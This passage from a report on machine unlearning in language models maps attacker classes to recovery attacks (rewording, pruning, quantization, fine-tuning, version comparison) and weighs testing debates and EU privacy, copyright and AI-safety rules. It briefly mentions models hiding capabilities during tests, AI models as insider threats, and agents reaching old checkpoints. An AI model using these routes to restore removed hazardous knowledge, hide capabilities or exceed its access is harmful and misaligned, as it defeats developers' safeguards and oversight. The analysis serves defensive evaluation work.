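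| Attack | Chat users | Fine-tuning customers | Holders of open weights | Insiders | The model reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Topic discovery | If they have a list of likely names | If they have a list of likely names | If they have a list of likely names | If they have such a list or the forget set | No |
| Benign fine-tuning | No | Yes | Yes | If they have the weights | No |
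| Direction removal | No | No | Yes | If they have the weights | No |
| Pruning | No | No | Yes | If they have the weights | No |
| Quantization | If the provider compresses the model | If the provider compresses the model | Yes | If they have the weights | If the provider compresses the model |
| Retraining with full control | No | No | Yes | If they have the weights | No |
| Version comparison | If they saved the old model's token probabilities | If they still have a copy based on the old model | If the old weights were public | Yes | No |
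| Reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries show which attacks each attacker's access allows, not how well those attacks work. For example, anyone with the weights can use pruning, but it recovered much less from models unlearned with NPO than from those unlearned with RMU.

A third of the 45 entries depend on a condition, and the provider controls many of these conditions. It decides whether to compress the model it serves, whether its API returns probabilities, and whether old fine-tuned copies keep running. Anyone making a claim about chat users should therefore describe how the provider has set up the service. Most entries in the insiders' column are conditional because the class includes both engineers who can copy the weights and contractors who can only type questions.

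The last column applies to a model that can only output text. A model working as an agent on its developer's computers might be able to start a training run or open an old checkpoint, which would give it an insider's access.

### Whether holders of open weights are the strongest attackers

On any one model, three of the classes can be ranked. A fine-tuning customer can type anything a chat user can, and someone with the weights can do everything the customer can and also edit the model. If $A(c, m)$ is the set of attacks that class *c* can carry out on model *m*, then

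$$A(\text{chat}, m) \subset A(\text{fine-tuning}, m) \subset A(\text{open weights}, m)$$

A model that withstood everyone who could download it would also withstand chat users. But a developer can rely on this only after testing the model against all the kinds of attack that downloading allows. Xiao and colleagues, for example, tested their method against retraining but not jailbreaks, so their results don't yet support a claim about chat users, even though chat users are the weaker class.

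Insiders don't fit into this ranking. Someone who has downloaded the unlearned model can prune or retrain it, while a contractor who can only query the pre-unlearning model can't do either. But the contractor can ask the original model for the answer, which the downloader can't do. A thief who has copied both sets of weights is stronger than either.

The ranking also applies to only one model at a time, and the attackers may be using different ones. Suppose unlearning cut a hosted model's score on a hazardous subject from 80% to 30%, and chat users can recover 0.6 of the loss, which brings the score back up to 60%. Suppose also that the best open model scored 55% on the subject before its own unlearning, and downloaders can restore all of that by retraining it. The chat users recover a smaller fraction of the loss but end up with the more capable model. The hosted model may also come with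 a search engine, a place to run code or a private database, which downloaders would have to supply themselves.

Every class of attacker can use reasoning, so it gives a downloader no advantage over the others. It is a different kind of exception because a defence that stops all the other attacks may do nothing against it. A model could pass every test of its weights and still work out that Tom is Nora's child.

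The attacker classes form a partial order, meaning that only some pairs can be ranked. Attackers with open weights are the strongest of the three classes that are outside the company and see only the unlearned model, but they aren't the strongest overall. No single set of tests covers every class.

### Testing a hosted model by changing its weights

Chat users can't change a hosted model's weights, so researchers disagree about whether its provider should test it with attacks that do.

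Che and colleagues argue for such tests. A search for harmful prompts gives only a lower bound on what a model might reveal, because nobody can try every prompt. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 128,000²⁰, or about 10¹⁰², prompts of just 20 tokens. Che and colleagues want developers to test models under more stress than they expect in use, much as engineers design buildings to carry several times the expected load. They also point out that weights can leak and that some providers sell fine-tuning. A company may also later publish a model it has kept private.

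The opposing view is that a test should match the access attackers really have. Ren and colleagues argue that suppression may be enough in many commercial settings if the model no longer reproduces the material under expected use. They would let developers prefer suppression to removal where it meets the practical requirements. Thaker and colleagues would start with the weakest reasonable attacker and add stronger ones once methods can withstand it. An attack from outside the threat model can also give misleading results. For example, soft tokens made a model produce answers it had never learned.

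Shankar and colleagues partly agree with both positions. They compare testing only a model's ordinary outputs to checking that a lock is engaged without trying to pick it. But they want developers to choose an unlearning method based on the attackers a deployment will face, and they accept suppression where those attackers can only send prompts.

The main evidence for testing weights is that fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on nearly all of Che and colleagues' models. Fine-tuning is therefore a conservative test of resistance to prompts, but not necessarily an informative one. Prompts raised the representation rerouting model's score by two points, while tampering raised it by 40. A provider with well-guarded weights might reject representation rerouting because of the 40-point rise, even though no prompt in the study came close to defeating it.

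Che and colleagues analyzed all eleven attacks and found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the attacks worked on different models, so many of the attacks probably exploit related weaknesses. But the strongest pattern separated the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers from everything else. Pruning and fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text behaved more like prompt attacks. A provider that wants to know which prompts might work next year would therefore probably learn more from milder tampering, such as pruning and Wikipedia fine-tuning, than from the attack that recovers the most knowledge.

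The evidence is limited, partly because it relies on a single original model. Che and colleagues also ran a similar experiment on nine models that hadn't undergone unlearning, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. They found no clear correlation between tampering and prompting attacks, though nine models are too few to be conclusive. They also acknowledge that the two kinds of attack may work through different mechanisms.

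A forecasting study could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would take unlearned models from several families that pass every current prompt test, and measure how much unlearned knowledge each recovers under pruning and various kinds of fine-tuning. They would then wait a year for people to invent new prompts. If the new prompts mostly broke the models that had done badly on these weight tests, providers of hosted models should run the tests. If nearly every model failed the weight tests, whether or not new prompts later broke it, the tests would not help predict which models are vulnerable to new prompts. Che and colleagues' study included a small version of this experiment, using an attack that the UK AI Security Institute withheld from most of the team. Results on the weight tests correlated less strongly with the success of that attack than with the success of published prompt attacks.

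The study wouldn't settle the argument about leaks, which depends on how likely someone is to steal a particular company's weights. It also isn't needed when a provider says that the knowledge is gone, because that is a claim about the weights, and anyone may test it by changing them. If the provider says only that chat users can't get the knowledge out, a successful weight attack is a warning but doesn't disprove the claim.

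### Erasure requests

Someone who asks a company to erase their data may have to worry about every class of attacker, because even one colleague or former partner who gets the data from the model could harm them. How far the company must go depends partly on data protection law, and European regulators define part of that question in terms of attackers.

The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, whether AI models trained on personal data, including language models, should always count as anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), the EDPB answered that they should not always count as anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. Authorities therefore have to judge each model separately.

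Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person whose data went into its training. One is that somebody could extract the person's data from the model itself, with little or no use of prompts. The other is that somebody could get the data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. Authorities have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or by anyone else. Relevant factors include:

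- the training data, the model and how the company trained it
- the setting in which the company releases or uses the model
- what other information a person might have, and what it would cost them in time and money to get it
- the technology available now and how it is developing

How likely an attack is depends heavily on the effort and access it requires. Anyone can round a downloaded model's weights to four bits with ordinary software, so a company that publishes its weights could hardly call quantization an unlikely means of attack. A search that needs both models' weights is much less likely if the company has released neither.

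The EDPB allows for different levels of testing. An authority may reach different conclusions about a public model, open to unknown people using unknown methods, and an internal one that only employees can reach. But it should still consider access by unintended people, the model leaking, and direct access to the model. The EDPB notes that measures which control outputs may not reduce the risk of direct extraction, so a filter on a hosted model may not be enough to make the model anonymous. Thaker and colleagues' guardrail paper defended such filters on the grounds that outsiders see only outputs.

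The provider's own means also count. If it keeps the pre-unlearning model and the forget set, it has an insider's access to the person's data. Unlearning the public version would not remove that access, which is another reason to delete the old checkpoints.

The EDPB also asks for documentation that most unlearning papers lack. Ideally, the company should record its threat model, who tested the model, when, how, and with what results. Passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. If an authority can't confirm that the measures worked, it may conclude that the company has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

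The Irish question was whether whole models are anonymous, which is a stricter standard than a single erasure request requires. A model can lose all data about one person and still contain data about thousands of others. Applying the same two conditions to the person who made the request is a natural way to test an erasure claim, but the opinion doesn't establish that passing this test would satisfy Article 17.

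On 7 July 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), under which data may be anonymous for one organisation but not for another. The public consultation ends on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The final version will replace a 2014 opinion on anonymisation techniques, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB had told authorities to use that opinion when they assess AI models, so the new approach should eventually apply to AI models too.

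Sidley explains that anonymity under the draft depends on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with it. The basic question in *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft, is "for whom is the data intended to be anonymous?" If the data is for the company's own use, the company's means matter. If it is for independent recipients, their means matter. If it is public, the company has to consider the means of everyone who might get access.

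This is close to defining an adversary class. Under this approach, a hosted model might be anonymous for a customer who can only send it prompts, but personal data for the provider that has the weights. If the weights were published, the customer could get them too, and the model might no longer be anonymous for that customer. It is still uncertain how authorities will apply the draft to language models.

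### Copyright

A copyright holder usually wants to stop a model from reproducing a work. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers who follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must use proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training content. For a chat service, suppression or an output filter can be enough. Shankar and colleagues likewise match copyrighted text to attackers who can only send prompts, and consider suppression adequate under ordinary conditions.

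That match fails once the provider sells fine-tuning, as Liu and colleagues' experiments with Murakami's novels suggest. A provider that does so should test fine-tuned copies as well as its standard model.

Open-weight models are a harder case, because users can remove any output filter released with them. The code's rule against infringing uses is also light for open-source developers. According to Gilbert + Tobin, they must warn users in the model's documentation that such uses are prohibited. A developer needs unlearning that survives quantization and retraining if it wants to promise more than a warning, or to claim that the text is no longer in the weights, whether or not anyone can make the model print it.

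### Hazardous knowledge

Whether suppressing hazardous knowledge is enough depends on how the developer releases the model, and European policy also takes the type of release into account.

The main text is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as carrying systemic risk. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that have signed the code, and xAI has signed the safety chapter.

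Signatories of the code promise safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking, taking into account how they release and distribute the model. The code doesn't require every model to withstand every attack. A developer that publishes weights has to expect attackers to retrain the model, while one that offers only a chat service may give more attention to prompts. The code's examples of suitable safeguards include filtering training data, training a model to refuse, and limiting API access to approved users. The list is open-ended but doesn't mention unlearning.

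When signatories test a model, they must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse it. They must also use methods that reduce the risk of a model hiding what it can do, and the suggested methods include prompting and fine-tuning. Where appropriate, test teams get access to hidden states, gradients and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must also leave a safety margin in case their tests missed something or someone gets around their safeguards. On the dispute about hosted models, the code therefore starts from realistic attackers but allows ample testing beyond their access.

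A separate part of the code deals with theft. Each signatory has to name the attackers its security should withstand, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The code describes such an outside group as about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. Insiders include disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models themselves. Few unlearning papers describe their attackers this precisely.

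A theft would matter so much because thieves with that budget could repeat any of the retraining experiments on small open models many times, though retraining a much larger stolen model would cost more. If they took only the unlearned weights, the developer would have to rely on restoring the knowledge being nearly as expensive as teaching it to a model that never had it. The thieves wouldn't need to retrain at all if they took the original weights, which still contain the knowledge.

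The security duties last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Unless a better open model already exists, they should cover a pre-unlearning model kept on a private server, because the code generally treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. Signatories must keep a register of everywhere they store unreleased weights, which would help a developer find all the copies it needs to delete. They must also run background checks on staff and contractors who might get access to the weights. This requirement may not cover contractors who can only query the model, so it probably would not cover the 50,000 people on Anthropic's feedback platforms.

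Under another provision, however, signatories that have released a model should generally give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards. This might give a developer that removed hazardous biology through unlearning a reason to keep the original and let more people use it. The code allows for stricter security and fewer evaluators in such cases, but a developer still can't destroy the original and also keep it available for study.

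### Two sample claims

The following claims are invented, but the first resembles many real ones:

> Our model has unlearned hazardous biology. It scores close to chance on WMDP and is robust to adversarial attacks.

The claim doesn't specify who the attackers are, what they tried or which version of the model they attacked. If someone downloads the weights and restores the knowledge by pruning, the developer can reply that the claim covered only prompts, and if a chat user restores it with a few lines of Hindi, that it covered only different prompts. Readers also can't tell from the claim whether the knowledge is gone or merely hidden.

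A better claim about the same model would be:

> People who can only send text to our hosted model and read its replies did not raise its accuracy on these 868 biology questions above 31%. The model scored 64% before unlearning and 27% after, so the highest recovery fraction was 0.11. In November 2026, we tested rewording, translation, invented conversations and safe worked examples, with up to 500 prompts per question. We tested the 4-bit version that customers use, with reasoning on and off. The API does not return probabilities. We do not claim that the knowledge is gone from the weights, or that this result holds against anyone who can fine-tune the model. We have kept the original model for 40 approved researchers.

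The second claim is weaker, but people can check it. If a new kind of prompt raised accuracy to 50% on the same service, users would know the protection had failed. Reaching 50% by pruning the weights wouldn't contradict the claim, though it would be a good reason not to publish the weights. If the developer later started selling fine-tuning or switched to a different compressed version of the model, it would have to run the tests again before repeating the claim.
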